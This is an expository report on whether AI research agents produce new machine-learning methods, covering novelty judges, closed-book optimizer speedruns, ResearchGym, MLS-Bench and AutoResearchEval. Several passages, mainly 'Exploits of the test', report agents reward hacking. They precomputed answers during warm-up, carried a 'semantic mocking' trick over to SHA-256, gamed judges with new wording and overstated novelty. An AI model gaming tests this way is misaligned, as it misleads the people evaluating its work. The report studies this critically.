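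Optimizers are harder to compare this way. If a benchmark records the model's weights during training, which is the obvious choice, an existing optimizer could look new just because it was run with a higher learning rate or a different seed. One way to avoid both problems is to give two optimizers the same momentum matrix and compare their updates by cosine similarity, which ignores step size.

For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 1), used earlier to compare Muon's variants, the similarity to Muon's update is 1 for NorMuon's and 0.99 for MuonEq's. A threshold of 0.75 would treat all three as the same method. Larger matrices would probably show bigger differences, but even a small difference in direction can add up over 3,000 steps, so the right threshold isn't obvious.

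Comparing updates is more useful for catching disguised copies. If two optimizers produce identical updates on a large and varied set of matrices, they are almost certainly the same method, even if their descriptions differ. This test would expose the diagonal-matrix version of row scaling.

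## Checking novelty with model judges and human experts

Comparing two optimizers' updates works only after someone has found the earlier optimizer, and most research ideas can't be compared that way at all. Many systems therefore have a judge, usually a language model and sometimes a human expert, decide whether an idea is new. In Bhushan and colleagues' test, a GPT-5 judge did better than similarity scores, but they had given it the earlier attempts to compare, while a judge of historical novelty has to find the earlier work first.

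### How a model judge works

A model judge usually extracts the main claim, searches the literature, compares the claim with the nearest papers and gives a grade. *NoveltyScope* (2026), for example, retrieves related papers, compares their tasks and contributions with those of the target paper, and uses four scoring roles to choose one of five novelty levels.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe an earlier version in more detail:

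1. A language model reads the proposal and writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. It uses the results of each search to write the next query, and stops after 100 papers or ten rounds.
2. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the top ten.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the proposal with each of the ten papers separately.
4. If any paper is substantially similar, the system discards the proposal.

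This check removed only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi's other results suggest that the figure was so low because the check missed many proposals that weren't new.

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research agents and found that only nine had any reported method of checking novelty.

### Where the steps fail

The search is the weakest step. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then measured how often two models recognised the copying:

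| What the judge had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal only | 1.3% | 32.7% |

If the models judged equally well after a search, the search must have found the source for about 58% of Claude's proposals and 77% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the disguised versions. Gupta and Pruthi gave 36 proposals to OpenScholar, a search system with 45 million papers, and to Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and neither caught any of them. Current models probably search better, but they still can't compare a proposal with a paper they haven't found.

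New wording can also hide an old idea. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, an AI proposal titled "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" matched a 2023 paper step for step. The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what the paper called a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. The 2023 paper's authors confirmed the match.

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tested novelty grading on its own by giving model judges the related papers. Its benchmark has 1,381 ideas from submissions to a machine-learning conference, with novelty grades from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel) based on the reviewers' scores. Of the 277 ideas in the test set, 15 have a grade of 1, and none of the seven models correctly identified any of them.

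GPT-5 had the best overall classification score, but its grades were off by 0.93 points on average, whereas giving every idea a 3 would have been off by 0.86. Its written reasons were much better than its grades and covered most of the reviewers' points. It evidently identified which parts of an idea were old but didn't lower the grade enough. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the same benchmark and found that they also avoided extreme grades.

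The judge may also share the proposer's blind spots. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions from 50 published papers with questions that GPT-5.5 wrote from the same background reading. For each paper, two experts and two models chose between the human authors' question and the best of five from GPT-5.5. The experts didn't know which was which. These are their verdicts on which question was less obvious:

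| Judge | GPT-5.5's question | Human authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a research gap but stayed too close to the background papers. Similarity scores would not have detected this, because the human questions were closer to those papers in embedding space. The experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the pairs, while two people with the same overall preferences would agree on 49% by chance.

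Neither model judge was GPT-5.5, so they weren't simply favouring their own work. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* that agreement between models may reflect "shared priors instead of shared standards", because models learn from much the same text. If neither of two models knows about an obscure paper, one can propose the paper's idea as new and the other can accept it. Prime Intellect's novelty wave was especially exposed to this problem because the agents checked their own ideas.

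### What experts found

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known study in which people judged AI-generated ideas, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine wrote one idea each, 79 reviewed ideas, and some did both. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style to hide who had written it.

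In 298 blind reviews, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant, including when Si and colleagues averaged the scores by idea or by reviewer. But the human ideas may not have been the researchers' best. Most of the researchers came up with their ideas on the spot, and on average they ranked them at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

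Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' agent, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers from another system, the AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy of the method in one or two papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method was a mixture of two or three earlier works.

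Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the researchers who wrote the suspected sources, and they confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24%. Including claims that nobody could confirm, the figure was 36%. The experts considered only two documents completely original. The confirmed cases included two of Si and colleagues' four examples. One was the "resonance" proposal, which their original reviewers had not recognized as a copy.

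Seven of the 12 confirmed cases were direct copies. The other five were closer to recombination, which might be acceptable in a more lenient novelty track. Telling experts to presume plagiarism may also have made them too suspicious. In four cases, the source authors lowered the score by at least two points.

### Why both results can be true

Si and colleagues measured how new the ideas seemed to informed readers, while Gupta and Pruthi measured how often a determined search found a source. Si and colleagues' reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, including the writing. They did some searching for earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to papers that made an idea less novel. But half an hour leaves little time to find a paper that describes the same method in different terms.

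An average novelty score can also fail to show that many ideas are copies. Suppose 24% of the AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study were copies, and that they scored the same on average as the other AI ideas. If the reviewers had found the sources and given those ideas a 1, the AI average would have fallen from 5.64 to 4.53, below the human average of 4.84.

That still wouldn't prove that the human ideas were more novel, because some of them may have been copies too. If more than about 8% were, the same correction would make the AI ideas rank higher again. Gupta and Pruthi didn't include any human proposals, so their study can't settle the comparison, but it does show that a high novelty rating is weak evidence that an idea has no precedent.

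### Judged new and proven new

Ding and colleagues distinguish "novelty-as-judged" from "novelty-as-valid". An idea has novelty-as-judged if a panel rates it as new and interesting, and novelty-as-valid if it proves both new and true after researchers have checked it against earlier work and tested it.

An idea that reviews well can therefore still fail, either because someone finds an earlier paper, as with the resonance proposal, or because the idea doesn't work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts carried out human and AI ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

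Some idea-generating systems run tournaments that compare hypotheses in pairs, but Ding and colleagues point out that this is still usually one model grading another. More rounds of judging can identify the idea the judge rates highest without providing any new evidence that it is original or correct.

Judging ideas one at a time also misses duplicates among the proposals. Si and colleagues' agent generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. A judge that compared each idea only with published papers could have rated the same idea novel many times.

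On the optimizer track, short training runs can verify a claimed improvement with fairly little compute, at least when the gain is large, but checking whether the idea is new still requires a literature search.

### Agreement between judges in 2026

In Si and colleagues' 2024 study, the best model judge agreed with human reviewers 53.3% of the time on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom. Reviewers agreed with each other 56.1% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

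Bao and colleagues made the largest comparison of model and expert ratings in 2026. They asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on problems from the scientists' own papers, mostly in biology and medicine, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. None of the three models they tested as judges had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on novelty or any other quality. Two of the models also rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than those in the papers, by 7.30 to 6.20 and by 6.67 to 4.36 on a nine-point scale. The scientists rated only AI hypotheses, so the study can't show how much of that difference was bias.

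The models in that study date from 2025. *InsightPro*, published in November 2026, reports the best result for a current model. Three experts scored 72 ideas on six qualities, including novelty. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts as much as they agreed with each other on every quality except soundness. Weaker judges had lower correlations with the experts, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B.

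This is good evidence that a strong model can rank AI ideas about as well as an expert. But all 72 ideas came from systems running Astra, so the test couldn't detect a preference for AI ideas over human ones. Correlation also doesn't measure how generous a judge is. If a judge added two points to every score, the correlation would stay the same, but many more ideas would pass a fixed novelty threshold.

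Comparisons like this can also make the model look better than it is. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) compares its model judge with the combined score of several reviewers, but compares the reviewers with each other in pairs. A combined score is easier to match because it contains less noise. For example, if a fourth expert had a correlation of 0.57 with each of three others, that expert's correlation with their average would be about 0.67.

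Training a judge on expert ratings may help too. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on their data. Given two hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist had rated as more novel in 69% of biology pairs and 64% of social science pairs. Independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, though that is a different task. A judge trained this way learns what experts think is new, so it may also learn their mistakes.

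### Choosing a check

The three kinds of check have different weaknesses:

| | Similarity score | Model judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per idea | Less than a cent | Several searches and model calls | $50 to $100 for two to four reviews at Si and colleagues' rate |
| Typical errors | Misses reworded copies and confuses methods with similar descriptions | Misses papers it doesn't find and rarely grades an idea as "not novel" | Miss sources unless they search hard, and often disagree |
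| Resistance to gaming | Low: odd ideas and new wording both help | Low to moderate: new terms and talk of research gaps can help | Higher, but new terms can still fool a hurried reviewer |

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) scores agents by running their code, partly because agents can game model judges with superficial novelty. Running the code measures its performance but not its novelty.

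Another limit of all three checks is that a search can disprove novelty by finding one earlier paper, but can't prove it. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, counts a claim of novelty as supported if a search finds no close match, but counts a "not novel" claim as fully supported only if the search finds a specific earlier paper. One AI reviewer called contributions novel in 83% of its claims about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers.

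A search that finds no precedent is still useful evidence that a proposal is novel. Suppose a quarter of proposals have a precedent, and a check that never flags a novel proposal catches between 51.3% and 68.5% of those that do, as the two models did in Gupta and Pruthi's test. A proposal that passes then has a 10% to 14% chance of having a precedent, down from 25%. Because some precedents are missed, a novelty track should report a pass as "no precedent found" and record what the judge searched and when.

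Organisers can save money by testing performance before they pay for expert reviews. Two reviews for each of the 38 ideas that Claude Code wrote up on 3 May would have cost $1,900 and taken about 40 hours. Only trust-region Muon had a result that was hard to attribute to chance, so it would have been better to spend the money on a second training run and one thorough literature search for that idea. If an entry passes both, organisers could publish the method and invite challenges, since anyone who knows of one earlier paper describing it can show that it isn't new.

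## Tests that withhold known methods or rule out tuning

Organisers can avoid some of the work of checking each idea by designing tasks so that an agent can't look up the answer or win by tuning. Prime Intellect's August study cut agents off from the literature. ResearchGym hides one published method per task. MLS-Bench limits what an agent may change and tests the result in several settings.

### The closed-book study

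In August, Prime Intellect gave the agents no internet access, to keep public submissions from distracting them again. It made 153 runs on the optimizer track with 18 models. Each run used a machine with eight H200 GPUs, and the longest took more than eight days. An agent could read its working folder, the training data and the installed software, and could connect externally only to the language model behind it. Another language model audited every run hourly for cheating and sandbox escapes. It found neither in hundreds of reports, and Prime Intellect then dropped the hourly audits.

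Agents started from tuned Muon, which needs 3,290 steps under the study's rules, and knew only that a better method existed. The best human claim was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, so the share of the gap it closed was

$$\frac{3290-2726}{3290-2600}=\frac{564}{690}=81.7\%.$$

That share may be slightly too low, because Prime Intellect's strict threshold adds 40 steps to the baseline's leaderboard figure, while the human recipe's 2,600 steps is the contestant's own figure. If the human recipe also needed 40 more steps, Fable 5 would have closed 564 steps of a 650-step gap, or 87%.

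These are the best runs of seven of the models:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Agent time | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
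| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.1 days | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one. Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day, so its lead over Opus 5 is partly due to running three times as long. After 24 hours, the two were 35 steps apart, which is less than the typical difference of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model at that point. But both stayed ahead of the other models when Prime Intellect compared them at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal output tokens.

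*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses for three models on the same task and found that the choice of harness had little effect on the records compared with this noise. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps in Prime Agent, Prime Intellect's harness, and 2,974 in the harness made by Kimi's developer. The harness did affect how agents worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code.

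### What separated strong models from weak ones

Almost every model found the same winning ideas. These included rescaling the gradient by different amounts in different directions, limiting the size of weights and updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. Prime Intellect concluded that the models differed mainly in how they ran and interpreted experiments.

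Weaker models rejected whole families of methods after one seed, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 discarded row normalisation twice because of scaling bugs in its own code. Stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when their noise estimate justified it. The instructions deliberately gave a noise estimate that was slightly too large. The agent measured the noise itself in 62 of roughly 100 runs, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

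Stronger models also revisited old results, since a change that does nothing in one recipe can help in another. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting called β₂ after the rest of its recipe had changed. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new normalisation had made them useless. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Twenty candidate changes make 190 pairs, which would take two days or more to test at 15 to 20 minutes a run, so an agent needs judgement about which pairs to try.

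Some agents tested an idea in a small simulation before using GPU time on it. Kimi K3, for example, searched for better coefficients for Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration. In its simulation, the usual coefficients produced singular values between 0.68 and 1.13, and the new ones produced values between 0.9991 and 1.0009. But training with the new coefficients ended at a loss of 3.2890, compared with 3.2868 for the usual ones, so the agent dropped the theory that singular values closer to 1 would improve training.

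All of this is good research practice, and it closed most of the gap to the human record. None of it requires a new mechanism, and Prime Intellect judged that no run had produced a fundamentally new method.

### Recall from training

Disconnecting an agent from the web doesn't remove what the model learned in training. According to the logs, Kimi K3 wrote its own version of SOAP and DeepSeek V4 Pro tried variants of PSGD. Both are published optimizers, and the agents had no way to look them up.

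An agent can remember a method and still fail to get it to work. Kimi K3's first SOAP run ended at a loss of 4.79, so the agent built a small test problem and found that SOAP's running statistics no longer matched the directions it was using. The repaired version reached 3.57, far worse than the roughly 3.31 of a Muon variant, and the agent rejected SOAP. Both agents' best spring recipes included SOAP, so the fault was probably in the implementation or settings.

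The 18 models also have different knowledge cutoffs. Training data from after March 2026 could include the MuonEq paper, while data from before October 2025 could not include the NorMuon paper. If a model from each group proposes row normalisation, the newer one may be reproducing a published method and the older one may have derived it independently. Most models found similar ideas, which could be because they were trained on the same papers or because the improvements were obvious.

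A more direct test would check whether a model finds a method published after its training cutoff. Success would be evidence that the agent invented the method, even though someone else had published it first.

Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty and couldn't tell whether it came from the speedrun or from a real limit of the models. The scoring may be one cause, because an agent that can keep improving its record with known methods has little reason to risk trying an unknown one.

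### Three levels of access

In July, Bakouch described plans for a benchmark with three levels of research access:

- No access: the agent has no web, papers or public records.
- Papers only: it can search research papers with a command-line tool, but can't use the live internet.
- Full access: it has papers, the web and the latest human records.

Bakouch planned to use every level on both the original speedrun and the optimizer track. The August study covers the no-access level on the optimizer track, plus a few trial runs with paper search.

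The differences between levels could be more informative than any single score. If an agent gained little from papers but a lot from public records, it would be better at improving other people's finished recipes than at turning a published idea into a recipe. GPT-5.5's results allow a rough comparison. Its best closed-book result was 3,234 steps, compared with 2,950 in the spring, when it had the web and recent human submissions. But it also had far more training runs in the spring and faced a different passing bar, so we can't tell from the difference how much the access helped.

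### ResearchGym: hiding the published answer

Organisers can also withhold a single method and leave the rest of the literature available. For ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues removed the new method from a published paper's code and asked an agent to beat the older methods that remained. The published result shows what human researchers achieved on the same problem.

The team began with 1,387 papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025. A language model and automatic filters reduced these to 90, and the team chose five by hand. The five cover learning new categories without forgetting old ones, reinforcement learning, splitting materials-science text into tokens, matching images with text, and explaining predictions from time series. Together they have 39 sub-tasks, most of which repeat a problem on another dataset or in another setting.

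To prepare a task, the team kept the data, baselines and evaluation scripts but deleted the paper's new method. They then temporarily restored the method to check that the code reproduced the published scores, and searched the stripped version for leftover hints. Agents could use the web, but a filter limited searches to pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers. The main model, GPT-5, had a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024, and two of the five papers appeared online as early as the following month.

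GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Doubling the time and money for the best run on each task didn't help. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 had similar trouble. Claude Code came closest to a published result, reaching 98.5% of the published score on the forgetting task, but the baseline already reached about 99%. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

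### The run that beat a published solution

GPT-5's one success was on the time-series task, where a method has to identify which parts of the input led to a model's prediction. The test replaces the parts ranked as most important, with either average values or zeros, and measures how much the prediction changes. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Replaced with averages | Replaced with zeros |
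|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (baseline) | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| TIMING (the hidden method) | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| GPT-5's method | 0.589 | 0.525 |

GPT-5's method was 27% better than TIMING on one measure and 13% worse on the other, for an average gain of 7%. It also did worse than the baseline on the second measure. The run finished only 14.3% of the task's sub-tasks, so there is little evidence that the method works on other datasets.

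Garikaparthi and colleagues credit the success to disciplined, step-by-step improvement, but the scores didn't rise steadily. The score on the first measure fell from 0.231 to 0.054 over about two and a half hours, and was still 0.126 a little over an hour before the final score of 0.589.

The method is sensible. Integrated Gradients normally explains the score of the predicted class, but GPT-5 explained the margin between that class and the runner-up. A sensor reading that raises the scores for "walking" and "running" equally doesn't help explain why the model chose "walking", and it doesn't change the margin. GPT-5 then smoothed the results over time and discarded negative contributions. Discarding them directly suits the way the test is scored, so some of the gain may be specific to that test.

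The method's novelty is less clear. The team found no earlier paper with the same combination, but a 2022 paper had already proposed explaining a prediction by contrasting it with the alternatives. GPT-5 didn't search the web in this run, though it could have learned of that paper in training. Two closer matches appeared in 2025, after the model's training cutoff, which the team calls "convergent discovery". Because of the 2022 paper, the method might well fail a novelty track that required a new mechanism, but it would probably pass one that accepted new combinations.

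### Ideas or execution?

To test whether GPT-5 failed for lack of ideas, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave it a short description of each hidden method and ran it once more on every task. On the tokenisation task, its score rose from 49% of the published score in its best run without a hint to 83%, still below the baseline. On the forgetting task, accuracy was 78.5% with the hint, 80.4% without it and 86.8% for the baseline. On the reinforcement-learning task, its plan was reasonable and captured the idea, but its data generator never produced any data, and it scored 71, compared with 4,102 for the published method.

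A low score on this kind of test is weak evidence that an agent lacks good ideas, because an agent can have a good idea and still fail. Running the same task with and without a hint is an easy way to tell whether the agent lacked a good idea or failed for another reason, but one hinted run per task is too few to measure the difference well.

Hiding the answer didn't make the agents' ideas varied, either. In more than 20 runs on the forgetting task, every method combined LoRA with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier categories. LoRA trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The team had left some LoRA code in place because the baselines needed it, and that may have steered the agents toward it. The instructions asked for novel ideas, but the score depended only on performance, so any known method that beat the baselines would have counted.

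### MLS-Bench: testing whether a method transfers

An agent can also score well on a benchmark by tuning a recipe to one model and one dataset. Bakouch noted that people in the speedrun community often say speedrun methods don't work at larger scale. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. Each task requires an improvement to one component that holds up in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

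Several rules are meant to make the method responsible for any gain:

- The agent may edit only the part of the code under study. The team made that part just large enough to hold every strong known method, and rejected a task if the known methods didn't reproduce their published results in it.
- Shared settings such as batch size and training length stay within fixed ranges.
- In tasks where the agent could enlarge the model, a program rejects submissions with too many parameters. Without this check, some agents beat the best human method simply by making the model bigger.
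- Each task supplies at least three human baselines, including the strongest the team could reproduce, so retrieving a well-known method should at best match the baseline.

In one task, the agent must find a better way to represent a language model's input tokens. The baselines include bigram hash embeddings, which METR counted as an invention of the NanoGPT speedrun. An agent that proposed these embeddings would therefore only tie with a baseline.

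The worst baseline on each measure scores 0 and the best scores 50. For measures with no upper limit, the score of a result *x* is

$$S(x)=100\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-(x-x_{\text{worst}})/\lambda}}-1\right),\qquad \lambda=\frac{x_{\text{best}}-x_{\text{worst}}}{\ln 3}.$$

If the worst baseline has 10 and the best has 20, an agent with 30 scores 80. The task score is the geometric mean over the settings, which lowers the score for uneven results. Scores of 80, 80 and 5 have an ordinary average of 55 but a geometric mean of 32, so a method that scores 50 in every setting would get a higher task score.

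In the main experiment, agents had no web search and could test their code three times. These are the average scores:

| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human baseline | – | 42.6 |

The human score is below 50 because different baselines win in different settings. No model matched the human baselines overall, but three of the five beat them on optimization and theory, where Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 against the baselines' 41.3. This area includes neural-network optimizers and problems such as automated tuning.

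Three tests leave little room for tuning, but they also leave few chances to fix a new method whose first version works badly. In a follow-up on five language-model tasks, Lyu and colleagues let agents split the computation for two full runs into as many as 20 smaller tests. Scores generally fell, with only GPT-5.4 improving, and the extra tests didn't help agents that chose their experiments badly.

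### Asking for innovation or for tuning

Lyu and colleagues also compared a prompt that asked for scientific innovation with one that asked for engineering optimization. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both. The other models tended to do better when told to optimize, especially after several rounds. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Prime Intellect's spring waves because the tasks were the same, but nobody rejected entries that weren't new.

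The two strongest models may have been as good at inventing as at tuning, or they may have worked in much the same way whatever the prompt said. The second explanation seems more likely, because experts who reviewed the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines they had been shown and presented the result as new. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, favored careful tuning over redesign. GPT-5.4 tried the most structurally different ideas but tended to exaggerate their novelty.

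Hidden settings were better at exposing overfitting. The team gave two longer automated searches, an evolutionary program and a system that kept training the model on its own results, access to only two of a task's three settings. Scores held steady or rose on the visible settings and fell on the hidden one. A speedrun has no hidden setting, so it would have recorded only the gains.

### What still gets through

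| Design | What it rules out | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book speedrun | Copying papers or public records during the run | Methods recalled from training, recombination and tuning |
| ResearchGym | Looking up the paper's own solution | Other known methods, leftover hints in the code, and gains that suit one measure |
| MLS-Bench | Bigger models, longer training, and gains that appear in only one setting | Combinations of the baselines, tuning of a method's own settings, and known methods that aren't among the baselines |

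All three designs let known ideas through, so organisers still have to check a winning method against earlier work before calling it new. The designs reduce the number of entries that need checking, and they can be combined. On the optimizer track, for instance, organisers could run agents closed-book and then rerun each record-setting recipe on a larger model and a different dataset that the agents had never seen. Recipes that depended on finely tuned settings would probably lose some of their advantage, and organisers could limit the literature search to methods that kept it.

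## How often agents produce new methods, and how well these perform

Three studies from the summer of 2026 checked large numbers of agents' solutions for novelty. Two found almost no new methods. In the third, an agent's solutions were more novel on average than those of human medal winners, but the study measured novelty only against public entries to the same competitions.

### What agents' best solutions consist of

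*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks in an evaluation called AutoResearchEval. Fifteen tasks involve optimizing software, ten are puzzles, seven involve developing a model, and four require fast GPU code. Each task starts with a working but deliberately poor program. The agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it, and a checking program then scores the result from 0 to 1 relative to the original and an expert's solution.

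The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro and LongCat 2.0, all running in Claude Code. Each model attempted every task three times, for 756 runs in total. Li and colleagues kept each model's best run on each task, which left 252 solutions to check for novelty.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the task description, the changes to the code and the agent's notes, and put each solution into one of eight categories. The table combines five of them:

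| Category | What it covers | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | Two or more known optimizations added together | 111 (44.0%) |
| Exploiting the test | Getting a high score without doing the intended computation | 16 (6.3%) |
| Novel approach | A core idea clearly outside the standard methods for the task | 3 (1.2%) |
| Five other categories | Tuning; new training data or rewards; one textbook replacement; searching for an answer and pasting it into the code; unclassifiable work | 122 (48.4%) |

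Stacking was the largest category for every model. On a task to speed up a text search program, for example, GPT-5.5 replaced the slow method with an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. That is the textbook solution, so it counted as a single replacement. Opus 4.7 started with the same index and then added about a dozen known tricks over more than 20 rounds. Both solutions got full marks, but neither counted as novel.

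Opus 4.8 had to check each solution for four signs of novelty: a technique from another field that isn't standard for the task, a reframing of the problem, an algorithm or data structure that isn't in textbooks, and a structural insight that the standard method would miss. If a case was unclear, it had to choose an ordinary category. Li and colleagues then reviewed every solution it had labelled novel and kept the label for three.

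By this definition, the 1.2% figure is more likely to be too low than too high. The review could catch ordinary solutions that Opus 4.8 had wrongly called novel, but not novel solutions that it had put in other categories. Even if Opus 4.8 missed four out of five novel solutions, the true figure would be only about 6%.

The sample also leaves out some new ideas because it includes only the final version of each model's best run. A new idea doesn't appear if the agent dropped it, or if the agent did better in another run with a conventional method. The study therefore measures how often a model's best work depends on a new idea, which is probably less often than the model produces one.

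### The three novel approaches

- GLM-5.2 designed a comparator, a circuit that decides which of two numbers is larger, that needs no spare bits for intermediate results. It combined gates that swap two bits depending on a third with a standard algebraic way of writing logical functions.
- Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frame of a video. Its solution estimated how parts of the image were moving and warped the previous frame to match, so the model didn't have to generate the whole frame from scratch.
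- LongCat 2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible in its stored weights. The standard method uses gradients to search for the most damaging bits. LongCat found a small set of bits in the BatchNorm layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, that acted as a chokepoint for the whole model.

Li and colleagues say that none of these solutions contains a new technical building block. The agents used familiar parts in a way that the standard approach to the task doesn't suggest.

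Kimi's idea is not new. Video compression has worked in a similar way for decades, by shifting blocks of the previous frame and storing the remaining error. The judge compared each solution with the task's standard technique and its own knowledge of the field. The judge's instructions allowed techniques borrowed from elsewhere. A novelty track that searched the wider literature would probably reject Kimi's solution.

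For LongCat, the manual review is better evidence than the verdict of the judge, Opus 4.8. The judge's instructions include, as an example of novelty, turning a bit-flip attack into an analysis of which weight makes the network collapse. LongCat did something very close to this, so Opus 4.8 had practically been told to accept it.

The three models ranked second, fifth and sixth of the seven by average score. Li and colleagues conclude that novel approaches don't concentrate in the best-performing models, but three cases are too few to show this. Even if all seven models were equally likely to produce a novel approach, there would be about a 36% chance that none of the three came from Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

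The three cases also do not show that novelty helped. Each solution scored at least as well as the same model's other two attempts at the task, but another model may have done better with a conventional method.

### Exploits of the test

When agents departed from standard techniques, they exploited the test more than five times as often as they found a novel approach. One task was to compute the Levenshtein distance (the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one string into another) for a million pairs of strings. Opus 4.7 worked out how the test generated its pairs, recreated all of them during the warm-up and calculated the answers in advance. It got full marks because it only had to look up the answers once the timer started.

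GPT-5.5 produced eight of the 16 exploits, so 22% of its best solutions were reward hacking. The other six models together produced eight exploits and three novel approaches, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The claim that exploits are more common than novel approaches therefore depends heavily on GPT-5.5.

Choosing the best of three runs also inflates the number of exploits, because exploits often score very high. If exploits always outscored legitimate solutions, a model that exploited the test in 2% of its runs would have an exploit as its best result on about 6% of tasks.

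Exploits can also spread from one task to another. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had agents write down lessons from one task and use them on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a trick it called "semantic mocking". When it then had to speed up SHA-256, a function that turns data into a fixed-length fingerprint, it calculated the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned the stored answer in the timed part. Its best score rose by 0.62, although its SHA-256 code was no faster.

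Novelty benchmarks are especially vulnerable to exploits such as a table of stored answers, which can score as novel because it differs so much from a legitimate solution. InnoGym's formula gives invalid entries no credit for novelty, but this only helps if the validity check catches the exploit.

### More novel than medal winners

Bhushan and colleagues used ten tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Their main comparison used GPT-5 and the smaller Qwen3-32B in the AIDE harness, with eight runs per task. Each run was limited to eight hours and ten attempts. An attempt started with a new plan and ended when the code ran and produced a valid score.

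They turned Boden's two kinds of novelty into grades and added a measure of performance:

- P-creativity is how much an attempt differs from the agent's earlier attempts in the same run.
- H-creativity is how much it differs from people's public solutions to the same competition, of which there were between 877 and 3,747 per task.
- Impact is how far the attempt closes the gap between a placeholder submission and the best human score.

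For an attempt *e* with score *S*(*e*), impact is

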